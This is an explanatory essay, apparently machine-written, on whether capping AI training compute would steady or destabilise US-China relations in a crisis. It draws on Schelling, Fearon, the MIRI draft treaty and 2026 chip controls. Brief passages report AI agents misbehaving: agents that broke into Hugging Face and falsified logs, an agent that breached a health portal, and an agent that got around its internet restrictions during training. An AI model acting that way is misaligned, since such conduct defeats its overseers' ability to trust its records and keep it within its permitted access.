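# Strategic stability effects of limiting AI training compute in a crisis

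## Strategic stability and limits on training compute

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to start a war or, more broadly, to engage in an arms race. Researchers have extended the idea from nuclear strategy to artificial intelligence, and some of them want governments to limit the computing power used to train the most capable ("frontier") models. Such a limit would mainly concern the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. Its advocates want it mainly because they fear that developers will build systems nobody can control, but it could also affect relations between the two countries. It might calm a confrontation by easing the fear that one side is about to gain a permanent lead, or it might create new disputes, such as over suspected cheating.

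No rival states are known to have agreed to limit training compute, so there is no record of how such a limit holds up in a crisis. The evidence comes from formal models, technical studies, the history of arms control and the events of 2025 and 2026. Conclusions drawn from a model and from a missile treaty can be wrong for different reasons, so it matters which one a claim rests on.

### What strategists mean by stability

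Crisis stability is the absence of strong incentives to act first once a confrontation has begun. In the usual definition for nuclear weapons, which comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a crisis is unstable when a government might use them first because it fears the other side is about to. Both governments may prefer peace and still end up at war, since each has to guess what the other expects.

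In the early 1950s, the United States kept its bombers and atomic bombs at a few crowded airfields, where a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed many of them. If war looked likely, Moscow had a reason to strike before the bombers took off, and Washington had a reason to launch them before Moscow struck. Each side could see the other's reason to act first, which strengthened its own. Submarine-based missiles weakened these incentives because an attacker that cannot find the submarines gains little by going first, and the defender can wait, check whether a warning is real, and still retaliate. The US Navy argued at the time that a small force certain to survive would deter as well as a much larger one on land and would give leaders more time to decide.

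Arms-race stability is the absence of strong incentives for a state to build up its forces because it expects its rival to do so. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, has argued that crisis stability and arms-race stability describe the same concern over different timescales. A government can decide on a first strike within minutes or days and raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days. Moving weapons to new bases takes months or years, and enlarging an arsenal takes years.

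Training compute belongs near the slow end of that scale. Developers need weeks or months to train a frontier model and often years to build the data centres for it, while a military crisis can begin and end in days. A compute limit therefore most directly affects arms-race stability. It affects crisis stability only to the extent that leaders in a crisis are already worried about how the arms race will end.

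Strategists have no agreed way to measure strategic stability, even in the narrow nuclear sense, and governments use the term differently. American officials usually mean the absence of reasons to strike first. Russian officials switch between that and much broader meanings, and Chinese officials have at times denied that the term applies to their country. Stability can also make small conflicts more likely, because a government may be more willing to start one if it feels sure the conflict will not turn nuclear.

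### Why compute, and why anyone can count it

Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic additions and multiplications that chips perform. A large model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, chips run through enormous amounts of data, measure the model's errors and nudge the weights to reduce them. For designs that use every weight on every piece of data, engineers estimate the total with a simple rule:

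training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

Governments would like to limit dangerous capability, but nobody can reliably predict it in advance. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, December 2026) reports that Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, told a Hong Kong forum that the companies building leading models may not know beforehand when one will cross the limits set for it. Compute is a usable stand-in for capability because developers know roughly how much a training run will take before they start it, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable models.

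Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same number of calculations, so a ceiling fixed in FLOP permits stronger models every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. To address both problems, they propose setting the ceiling low and restricting research on algorithms as well. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting chips, and a plan that relies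 on compute limits alone would have to do without it.

Counting chips is possible because frontier training needs thousands of them, and they are expensive, specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain. The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip often used as a unit of measurement, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while ten thousand would need about three days. The ten thousand chips would also draw some 7 megawatts before cooling and cost around $300 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025. A government can hide sixteen chips in an office, but hiding ten thousand is much harder because it must also hide their power supply and the building around them.

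However, the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for users (inference), so an inspector who has found a data centre still has to work out how the operator is using it.

### Four forms of limit

Proposals to "limit AI compute" can mean different things. The mildest is monitoring without a ceiling, in which states report their large training runs or let others observe them, but remain free to train whatever they like. Each state learns how fast its rivals are moving, and none gives up any capability.

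A compute cap limits the training compute that any one model may use. Developers can still train models below the cap, and get better at doing so. A pause, whether agreed or self-imposed, goes further by halting the training of more capable models while existing ones stay in use. In a staged reduction, states tighten a limit in agreed steps, and each step depends on compliance with the one before. Each state gives up a little at a time, so it risks less if the other side turns out to be cheating early on.

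These forms overlap in practice, as the MIRI draft shows. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition under the United States and China, with three bands of training:

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The chip rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the assumptions used above, they could reach the lower threshold in about 18 days but would take years to reach the upper one. The rule therefore makes the ban above the upper threshold much harder to evade than the monitoring required between the two.

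This cap would be close to a pause in effect, because developers had already exceeded it when the paper was written. The paper estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an American one, which is four to five times the ceiling. It describes models of this kind as near the frontier in 2025, and it is hard to see how a developer could train a new frontier model in late 2026 within the same ceiling. Developers publish too little about many leading models for outsiders to estimate their training compute with confidence, which is a problem for a treaty that would depend on such figures. Existing models would stay in use, and parties could change the thresholds during negotiations or later.

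The draft proposes a halt, introduced in stages, that would last until the safety problems are solved, potentially for decades. Its main motive is the fear that AI will escape human control. It includes geopolitical destabilisation among the other dangers that a halt could reduce, but as a side benefit. The draft is best read as a detailed account of what a strict limit would involve. It is weaker evidence about how such a limit would fare in a confrontation, particularly since its enforcement measures include disrupting other states' projects. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, is based on the same idea.

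Plan A, the course set out in *AI 2040*, puts the steps in a different order. *AI 2040* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, developers would reach superintelligence in 2030 if governments did nothing. Instead, the United States and China lead countries to an agreement in 2029 to share research data so that all of them can enforce the safety rules. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035. A formal pause follows until 2040, and then developers resume scaling up to superintelligence.

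Outside descriptions of the plan vary. Semafor, a news site, presented it as a temporary pause of frontier research, while *A short summary of AI 2040* compares it to an arms control deal under which research on aligning and controlling AI continues. The plan's authors contrast it with "Plan S", a complete and permanent pause. Life would still change quickly under Plan A. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, mentions economic growth roughly doubling every year and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

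For stability, the important difference between Plan A and the MIRI draft is what the parties would have to check. Between 2030 and 2035, Plan A limits capability, and a suspicious rival would find "as good as a top human expert" much harder to confirm than a number of chips or calculations. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. A scenario of this kind can show that a sequence of steps is coherent, but not how likely governments are to take them.

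### Which crisis, and which came first

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it was in force before the crisis began. If a confrontation over Taiwan begins in the fourth year of a compute cap, inspectors already work in the data centres, and each side has years of useful records of the other's normal activity. But the crisis can also weaken the limit. A government preparing for war has ordinary military reasons to send foreign inspectors home, and its rival may take their departure as a sign that a secret training run has begun.

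A limit that governments adopt because of a crisis starts without inspectors or records. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would first have to locate the world's existing AI chips, which is unlikely to be possible within a two-week crisis. A crisis can, however, create political will. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that significant AI safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. Scher and colleagues accept that the will for their agreement does not exist today, but want measures ready for when leaders do mobilise. If they are right about the politics, governments are least likely to have the kind of limit that is easiest to operate in a crisis, which is one with years of practice behind it.

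The effect of a compute limit also depends on how the crisis starts. In a military crisis, such as one over Taiwan, AI is a secondary issue, and the limit becomes important if leaders believe that AI will determine who wins or who is stronger a few years later. A crisis could also start over AI itself, for example over a suspected breakout, which is a secret or sudden return to prohibited training to gain a lead. Without a limit there could be no breakout crisis, so the limit adds a new risk, though it may also reduce the fear of an open race.

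Loss of control over AI can happen without any prohibition in place. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry during a standoff at sea, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the breach was an accident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguished for VOA between accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She also raised the possibility of an incident affecting nuclear command and control, in which a crisis that began with AI would become a military one almost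 at once.

A limit on training compute could make future losses of control less likely by preventing developers from building more capable models. It would do little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because it would leave existing models running.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand in late 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had not committed to slowing AI development. President Donald Trump sees AI as a contest with China, and in September he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the United States had to win it. He dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

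The administration has instead asked companies for internal controls. In early December, officials met the signatories of its voluntary AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls a month later. The listed measures do not include a compute cap or a pause.

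Beijing has rejected the AI slowdown that American executives proposed. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and for tighter curbs on Chinese model makers to preserve the American lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the slowdown. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-owned *China Daily* called the executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to keep American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published by the state-backed *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who believed both sides of the American debate aimed to contain China. Editorials like these indicate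 the official mood but are a poor guide to what Chinese negotiators might accept in private.

Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI strategy, took a similar line in December, telling the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, Kanchwala reports. An official Chinese safety framework published in September likewise called for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. Amodei wants to limit the speed of this process, and Plan A would ban its runaway form. If the two governments ever discuss a limit, recursive self-improvement is a more promising place to start than a general slowdown.

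The proposal Beijing rejected came from American companies and would have tightened restrictions on Chinese ones. Its reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to equal limits with inspections on both sides, which Washington has not publicly offered. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping produced a dialogue on AI risks and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The summit produced no limit on development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks this may be close to the most the two countries can agree to at present, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

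## How a limit changes the incentive to act first

In a crisis, leaders in Washington or Beijing might decide that waiting is riskier than acting. If a limit had stopped training, they could resume it, openly or in secret. They could disable the rival's compute with a cyberattack, sabotage or missiles. Or they could use ordinary military force, for example over Taiwan, before AI shifted the balance of power against them.

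These actions differ greatly in their consequences. A secret training run might do a government little harm if nobody discovered it, whereas an attack on Taiwan could start a war between nuclear powers.

A state acts preemptively when it strikes first because it believes its rival is about to act, and preventively when it acts now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later. A Chinese attack on American data centres would be preemptive if Beijing expected an American attack the next morning, and preventive if Beijing was acting because it expected the United States to have an unbeatable lead in two years. A limit on training compute can weaken one of these motives while strengthening the other.

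### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explained preemption with the example of a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to. He might also shoot because he thinks the other expects him to shoot, and so on without end.

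Schelling used a simple game to test whether small fears of attack build on each other until somebody fires, and found that between rational players they do not. He gave each player a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise −0.5. If each player had a 20 percent chance of attacking wrongly, both still chose peace. If each had an 80 percent chance, both chose to attack. The switch from peace to attack came abruptly at 50 percent. If even one player's chance passed that point, the other had to strike first, and because both knew this, both chose to attack.

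Schelling found two ways fear can feed on itself. The first is nervousness, if it makes people more likely to shoot. The second is an imperfect warning system, which may miss an attacking plane or report a seagull as one. For a given budget, a government can usually miss fewer real attacks only by accepting more false alarms. A government that becomes more afraid of an attack will sensibly accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. That gives its rival a reason to accept more of them too. Depending on the numbers, the process either settles down or runs out of control.

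A compute limit would depend on a warning system of this kind. A government that grew more worried about a breakout might act on weaker evidence, such as an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use. This could lead to a spiral even if both governments were behaving rationally.

Schelling also concluded that a state can gain by improving its enemy's warning system or by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. By the same reasoning, a state that intends to obey a compute limit benefits if its rival can check that it does.

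### An illustration with numbers

A small example shows how a limit can change the decision to act first. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to act or wait. If both wait, neither loses anything. If only one acts, it loses *a* and the one that waited loses *b*. If both act, each loses *c*, which is smaller than *b* because neither has caught the other unprepared.

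If a government believes that its rival will act with probability *p*, waiting costs it *pb* on average and acting costs it (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

Here *a* is the loss from acting when the rival would have waited, and *b* − *c* is the extra loss from waiting when the rival was about to act. Schelling gives an equivalent rule for his own game.

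| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | Acting first is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted race | 4 | 10 | 8 | *p* = 0.67 |
| Limit with timely warning of a breakout | 4 | 8.5 | 8 | *p* = 0.89 |
| Limit with an undetected breakout | 4 | 16 | 8 | *p* = 0.33 |

A ceiling on training compute could make acting first more or less attractive, depending on how soon a government would detect a rival's breakout. With timely warning, a complying government can restart its own training soon after the rival does, so it ends up only slightly worse off than if both had broken out together. It would have to be 89 percent sure of a breakout before acting first made sense. If the rival could break out undetected and build a long lead, a one-in-three chance of a breakout would be enough.

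Penalties can also raise the threshold. If a government lost trade and allies for breaking the limit, so that *a* rose from 4 to 8, the threshold in the last row would go from 0.33 to 0.5. The limit would also affect *p*, because years of clean inspections should lower it and the departure of inspectors would raise it.

In this example, both governments would wait if each were sure the other would too. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon finds it implausible that two states would fail to resolve such a problem by talking. If he is right, a hotline and a few frank conversations might do more for crisis stability than the details of the limit.

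Talking helps much less if a government does better by acting first even when its rival would have waited. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The threat of retaliation does not help, because the loser may not survive to retaliate. In the example above, a government faces this problem when *a* falls below zero, as it might if a secret training run brought a lead and no punishment. There is then no threshold, because acting first is better whatever the government believes about its rival. A treaty can prevent this only if cheats are likely to be caught and punished.

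### The commitment problem

A government that feels safe today may still fear what its rival will be able to demand in five years. Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem, in which two states can see a deal that both prefer to war but cannot trust each other to keep it. A rising state might sincerely promise to make no new demands once it is stronger, but nothing will stop it from using its strength later, and the declining state knows this. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, and it may do so even if it does not expect the stronger rival to attack.

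In his model, neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions, which suggests that transparency alone may not keep the peace. An inspector can report that a data centre is idle today, but not what its owner will do in three years.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that preventive and preemptive wars can both arise from a large, rapid shift in power. A state that keeps talking when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first, which itself shifts power. Fighting becomes rational when the shift from one round of bargaining to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

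Suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of whatever the two states are fighting over, and that both care almost as much about the future as about the present. Under Powell's formula, the declining state prefers war if it expects the rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points in one step. A sudden rise of 40 points would therefore be enough, but four separate rises of 10 points would not, because the two sides could adjust their bargain after each one. The threshold is the same in the formula for surprise attack, where no settlement is safe if striking first rather than second improves a state's chance of winning by more than 25 points.

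The best theoretical argument for limiting compute is that a cap might turn one sudden change in power into several gradual ones that diplomats can keep up with. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit the sources of its new strength, since doing so may avert an attack. He cites the old European custom of compensation, under which a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. But the main argument against a cap comes from the same formula. If a cap gives a large advantage to whoever breaks it first, it reduces the danger of preventive war but increases the danger of preemption.

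The theory may not fit the real decision, because both models treat each country as a single decision-maker and nobody knows how much a given lead in AI would improve a country's chances in a war. Fearon thinks that preventive motives have been more common and more important than preemptive ones. Even in July 1914, he argues, military leaders began to worry about the advantage of striking first only late in the crisis, and they also had political reasons to let the other side go first. German leaders had worried about the growth of Russian power for much longer. If AI follows this pattern, a limit's effect on long-term expectations will matter more than its effect on the last few days before a breakout.

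### What an open race does to the same incentives

An unrestricted race also gives governments reasons to act first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that advanced AI creates particularly severe commitment problems because the first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. That country could outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons or undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to act before the leader built superintelligence.

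*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND, contains differing views on how dangerous the race is. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller points out that this belief could prompt a strike whether or not the technology would ever work. Both arguments favour slowing the race.

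Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view in the same collection. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. States are then likely to misjudge each other. A faster and more open race might be safer because it would end the uncertainty sooner. If Kreps is right, a long pause could do harm by keeping both sides uncertain for years.

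Her argument is weaker against a well-monitored limit, because monitoring is another way to reduce uncertainty. It is also unclear why competitors would be open with each other during a race. But her argument is a fair criticism of a limit that stops progress and leaves each side guessing what the other has in reserve.

### A limit that both sides accept

A mutual limit most clearly improves on an open race when both states would otherwise expect a sudden change in power. If the leader has stopped training more capable models, its rival has less reason to attack now, and if the cap also restrains the follower, the leader has less reason to fear being overtaken. Neither state has to trust the other's promises about the distant future, as long as each can see that the other is complying and could respond to a breach.

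The limit also makes resuming training more tempting, because the gain from cheating grows with the other side's compliance. A training run during a pause might gain months on a rival that has stopped, while the same run in an open race would gain only a small advantage over a rival training just as hard.

Schelling noticed a similar problem with limits on nuclear missiles. To deter a surprise attack, a government needed enough missiles to survive it, and the low ceilings favoured by people who wanted disarmament might leave too few. A strict compute limit could likewise leave a complying state without enough working capacity to respond to a breakout. The MIRI draft's low ceiling makes forbidden training easier to spot, but it could also make the advantage from exceeding it larger relative to what everyone else is allowed to have.

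Secret cheating would also make bargaining harder. In Fearon's account of the war between Japan and Russia in 1904, Japanese leaders knew much more than the Russians about how well their forces would perform, but they could not prove it without revealing their plans. The Russians refused to compromise with a country they thought was weak, and Japan attacked, although its own chief of staff put the chance of victory at about half. Similarly, a state that had secretly trained beyond a cap could not use its new strength in negotiations without admitting the breach, so its rival would go on bargaining as if that strength did not exist.

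A mutual limit seems likely to steady relations when each side can reliably check the other's compliance and neither has much to gain from a short head start. If checks are poor and a head start might be decisive, an open race could be safer in a crisis. This conclusion comes from theory, since there is no real case to compare it with.

### A pause by one company

In August 2026, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Both pauses were for safety reasons, and neither was part of an agreement with a foreign government.

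A rival government would have struggled to confirm either pause. It could have noticed that OpenAI released a product late or not at all, but companies delay products for many reasons. The data centres could have stayed just as busy serving users. The August pause would have been especially hard to detect because it covered only some kinds of training and was shorter than a typical frontier training run.

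The announcements also probably gave Beijing little reason to change its mind about the United States. Fearon shows with a simple bargaining model that a rival should ignore a statement a government can make without giving anything up, since the government will say whatever gets it the best deal. A statement carries more weight if a government with worse intentions would have been unwilling to make the sacrifice it required. OpenAI probably did lose some time by pausing, but that loss fell on the company, and other American developers remained free to train. China could reasonably have learned something about OpenAI's caution, but very little about Washington's intentions.

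Even a verified pause by every American developer would have mixed effects. It would give China less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough, and might reduce any preventive motive in Beijing. It would also let Chinese developers close the gap, which could make Washington more anxious each month. The United States would still have its chips, so it could resume training at any time. Fearon's rising state becomes safer by limiting the *sources* of its strength, and a company's promise to wait does not limit those sources if its data centres stay intact.

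Compared with an open race, a pause by one company is unlikely to change either government's incentives much. It might matter as a first step if the company let foreign or international inspectors verify it, because that would show such verification is possible. It could also backfire if Washington responded to the lost time by tightening its restrictions on China.

### Chip controls as an imposed limit

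The United States already tries to limit China's training compute without China's consent. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been able to rent them in other countries. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore-based Megaspeed International has provided them with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It describes the rule as the latest attempt to limit China's use of American chips to train its best AI models.

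The new control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs an American licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of what chips can do, and it can apply to one data centre or to several that share their work. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for a restricted customer.

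The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. A company that kept training could therefore pass that ceiling within its allowance. The rule makes frontier training slow and inconvenient, because the leading developers use far more chips than that, but it does not cap the compute used to train any one model.

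The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-related companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions among preapproved entities are exempt, and gives 19 November as the rule's effective date.

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman immediately called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked Washington to settle the dispute through talks. The rule appeared days before Xi was due to host Trump in Shenzhen, when officials also expected to hold their first dialogue on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026).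 A new restriction at such a time could easily make a mutual limit harder to discuss.

An imposed limit changes incentives differently from an agreed one. China has not promised to stop training, so it breaks no treaty if it trains as much as it can. In return, it gets no inspections of American data centres and no ceiling on American models. Denying China chips may make Washington less afraid of being overtaken, but it gives Beijing reason to expect a growing American lead, the expectation that drives preventive war in Fearon's and Powell's models. Beijing would have less reason to expect this in an open race where both sides could buy the same chips, although American officials would probably be more worried.

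#### Taiwan and the oil embargo of 1941

The concern is greatest over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. If China can buy those chips, it has a lot to lose from a war that destroys the factories. The less it can buy, the less it has to lose. Chinese leaders might even see an advantage in a war that deprived the United States of the chips too.

People who worry that a limit could push a country to act first sometimes point to Japan in 1941. That summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan depended on American oil, and its reserves were shrinking. Its leaders concluded that they would soon be unable to fight, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor and began to seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia.

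The comparison is disputed for good reasons. Japan was already fighting a large war in China when the embargo began, and had plans to expand southwards. It was using up its oil stocks, so every month made its position worse. Chips keep working for years, and China can make its own, though not yet as good as the best foreign ones. Japan could also hope to capture oil fields and use them, whereas China could not count on making advanced chips in captured Taiwanese factories, because they need foreign machines, materials and technical support. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, which makes a deliberate war far more dangerous than it looked to Japan's leaders.

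For those reasons, the 1941 case is poor evidence that chip controls will lead to an attack on Taiwan, though it better supports the narrower point that denial can make a government feel it is running out of time. How strongly Beijing feels this about AI is unknown. It responded to the November rule by threatening countermeasures and asking for talks, which fall short of preparing for war.

### The argument for denial over limits

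Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject a negotiated cap as the alternative to chip denial. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, their July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that "count-and-cap" arms control misunderstands AI. A treaty can count missiles because a missile is always a weapon, but the same AI model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting equipment could not tell which it was doing. In their view, AI is an industrial capability, countries compete over the chips, factories, talent and electricity it needs, and two countries cannot limit its military uses without limiting much of their economies.

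Dodge and Hochberg also think that a limit would favour China, which is behind in models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it caught up. Courts would make American companies obey a treaty, but the Chinese Communist Party could decide to ignore it. They point to German violations of the Versailles Treaty and to the Soviet Union's compliance record. They add that treaties limited what the United States could learn about the restricted weapons, while a country willing to cheat went on learning. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing and to develop their own AI as quickly as possible.

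The objection is partly right, since counting chips does not show what they are being used for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also conclude that traditional arms control suits AI badly. They place AI in a "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to look into both sides' military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks.

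The example of the legal brief works better against a ban on certain uses of AI than against a limit on training. Enforcing a training limit requires establishing whether someone has carried out a very large calculation, which is difficult but doesn't involve telling briefs from phishing emails. Dodge and Hochberg say that ceilings cannot work for computing power, but the controls they want on cloud access and on chips already in use abroad would require much of the same information. The November rule applies such controls through a numerical threshold and records of who is renting the chips. A government able to enforce that threshold in Malaysia has solved part of the problem of counting, but it still has no way to count chips inside China, where only an agreement would let inspectors in.

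Whether a limit favours the laggard depends on where governments set it. A ceiling above China's current level and below America's would let China catch up while the United States waited, as Dodge and Hochberg fear. A ceiling below both countries' levels would stop both, and the leader would keep its existing models. Beijing's September rejection of a slowdown is weak evidence that it would not exploit a limit, because nobody had offered it an equal one.

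Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of key technologies will lose half its force in five to ten years, and believe that good policy could push this closer to ten. If so, the United States has a temporary advantage. It could use that advantage in a race it might later lose, or as leverage to negotiate a limit while it is still ahead. Dodge and Hochberg reject a limit because they expect China to cheat, and they are right to do so if cheating would go unnoticed. If checks were good enough, the fact that the lead is temporary would be a reason to make a deal soon.

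Dodge and Hochberg write that states will risk war for interests they value highly enough, and they believe that China sees advanced AI as essential. But they do not consider whether China might go to war over a policy of denying it AI for as long as possible, which is the danger that matters most for crisis stability. Schelling (2005) took a broader view of defence in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960. He argued that cooperating with an enemy to prevent surprise attacks could be part of a country's military policy. His argument answers the claim that only a naive government would want a compute limit, though it does not prove that a limit would work.

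According to a note in the paper, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing the argument about count-and-cap, from ideas developed in a conversation with one of the paper's authors. This does not make the argument any worse.

### Could an AI lead survive a first strike?

AI has no obvious equivalent of the submarines that let a country retaliate after losing most of its other forces. Large data centres are easy to find and impossible to move, which makes them more like the crowded bomber bases of the early 1950s. A government that relies on a few data centres for its lead might feel that it must use that lead before a rival destroys them.

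Some parts of an AI programme would survive an attack better than its largest data centres. A developer can copy a model's weights to many secret locations, and a smaller data centre may still be able to run the model after the largest ones are destroyed. Researchers can also move. The state might then be able to keep using its existing AI, including for military purposes, but these measures would not preserve its ability to train the next model. A nuclear force can deter an attack as long as it could still cause terrible damage afterwards, even if the enemy's force is better. A lead in AI, however, depends on how a state compares with its rivals, so a state whose models survived intact could still fall behind.

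Nuclear weapons may themselves reduce the incentive to act first. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep systems off networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If he is right, a country that falls far behind in AI can still deter an invasion. A surprise breakout would then be harmful but not fatal, so acting first would be less attractive. Mueller's point about belief still applies, however, because leaders who doubt that their deterrent will survive may act on that doubt even if it is mistaken.

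Mueller describes three ways a state can discourage an attack on its AI programme. It can protect its facilities and make them easier to repair, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something it would lose by attacking, such as shared technology or greater openness. Threats to retaliate are less convincing when the attack is covert and nobody can prove who did it.

Under a compute limit, the closest thing to a second-strike force might be the ability to restart training quickly after the other side cheats. A state could keep chips in protected sites, with the data and engineers ready. It would then lose less if its rival cheated first, so it would be less tempted to act on suspicion alone. But the same preparations would also let it break the limit first, and its rival would have trouble telling which purpose they served.

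## How much time a pause leaves to answer cheating

A complying state can safely wait for better evidence if it would still have time to respond after its rival cheated. Whether it would depends on the catch-up time and the response window. Catch-up time is how long a follower that keeps training needs to reach a leader that has halted. The response window is how long a complying state has to discover a breakout and answer it before the advantage is lost.

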